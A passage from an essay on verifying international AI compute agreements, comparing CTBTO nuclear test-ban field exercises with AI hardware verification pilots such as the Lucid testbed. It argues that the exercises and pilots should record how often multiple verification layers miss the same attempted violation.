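The exercise did not measure joint misses either. CTBTO (2023) describes an evaluation that used document reviews, observation, interviews and questionnaires to judge progress since a 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan. Mackby reports that some inspectors missed obvious signs, some equipment failed, and the team took too few samples. Nobody appears to have recorded which techniques would have missed the site on their own.

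The search method would have made this hard to record anyway. Inspectors used the more intrusive techniques only where earlier ones had found something interesting. If the flights and photographs had missed the right area, the inspectors might never have taken soil gas samples there, however good their sampling equipment was. An AI inspectorate that used power readings to decide which data centres to visit would have the same dependence. To measure it, trial organisers would need to send inspectors to some sites the readings had cleared.

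Cost is another obstacle. The Jordan exercise cost about $20 million, half of which came from outside contributions, including some in kind. At that price, the 195 attempts calculated earlier would cost nearly $4 billion. Such exercises are also rare. The CTBTO scheduled the next one for October and November 2026 in Namibia, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025).

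Field exercises can reveal problems that a laboratory test would not. After the United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a nuclear warhead in 2010 and 2011, scientists at Los Alamos found that the participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, as FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports. A treaty regime that depends on whistleblowers and interviews would probably face similar problems. But an exercise can't fully reproduce a real inspection, and a CTBTO conference abstract, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), calls this artificiality unavoidable.

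### The AI verification pilots

Tests on computer hardware should be much cheaper to repeat. The most relevant AI project is the Lucid testbed mentioned earlier, which Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes in detail. The testbed has two eight-chip servers inside a research institute that runs ordinary work on them at the same time.

The system is meant to verify claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. It combines signed statements from the hardware with measurements of power use and network traffic. A device called an Assurance Node compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

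The host institute runs the red team and sets its test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. This is a good basis for joint trials, because a developer who knew the plan could strengthen the system against those particular attacks. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts.

The project has several targets for its 18 months of work:

- estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%
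- detect unauthorised movement of the chips
- detect network traffic above agreed limits
- fix every serious security flaw found during the tests

None of these targets is a joint miss rate. Lucid plans to find out which combinations of mechanisms survive attack, but a combination could survive because one strong mechanism caught everything. To learn about dependence, the red team would also have to record each mechanism's result on every attempt. These results are comparable only for mechanisms that check the same claim. For example, evidence of a chip's location would not be expected to reveal which model the chip is running.

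Those records should have a separate entry for the Assurance Node, the device that compares the evidence. Lucid says that its overlapping layers avoid reliance on a single root of trust, but a fault in the Node could make several mechanisms miss a violation at once. If the red team recorded only the final verdict, nobody could tell whether the individual measurements or the comparison had failed.

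Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale the system from sixteen chips to a hundred thousand, and that the system cannot check undeclared computing. Lucid does not consider the design ready for a treaty.

Other pilots are at an earlier stage for this purpose. Lucid, citing Amodo's own review of the field, reports that red-teaming has not started on systems that re-run declared work, such as Amodo's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) invites criticism of its assumptions about attackers, but it has no miss rates to report because it proposes a design, for equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres.

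None of these exercises or pilots has reported how often two layers missed the same attempted violation. The Lucid testbed could probably start collecting this data with little extra work, because its red team already plans to attack several mechanisms on the same machines. Pairs of layers that include whistleblowers or interviews would be much harder to test, because each attempt needs new staff who don't know what the organisers are looking for.
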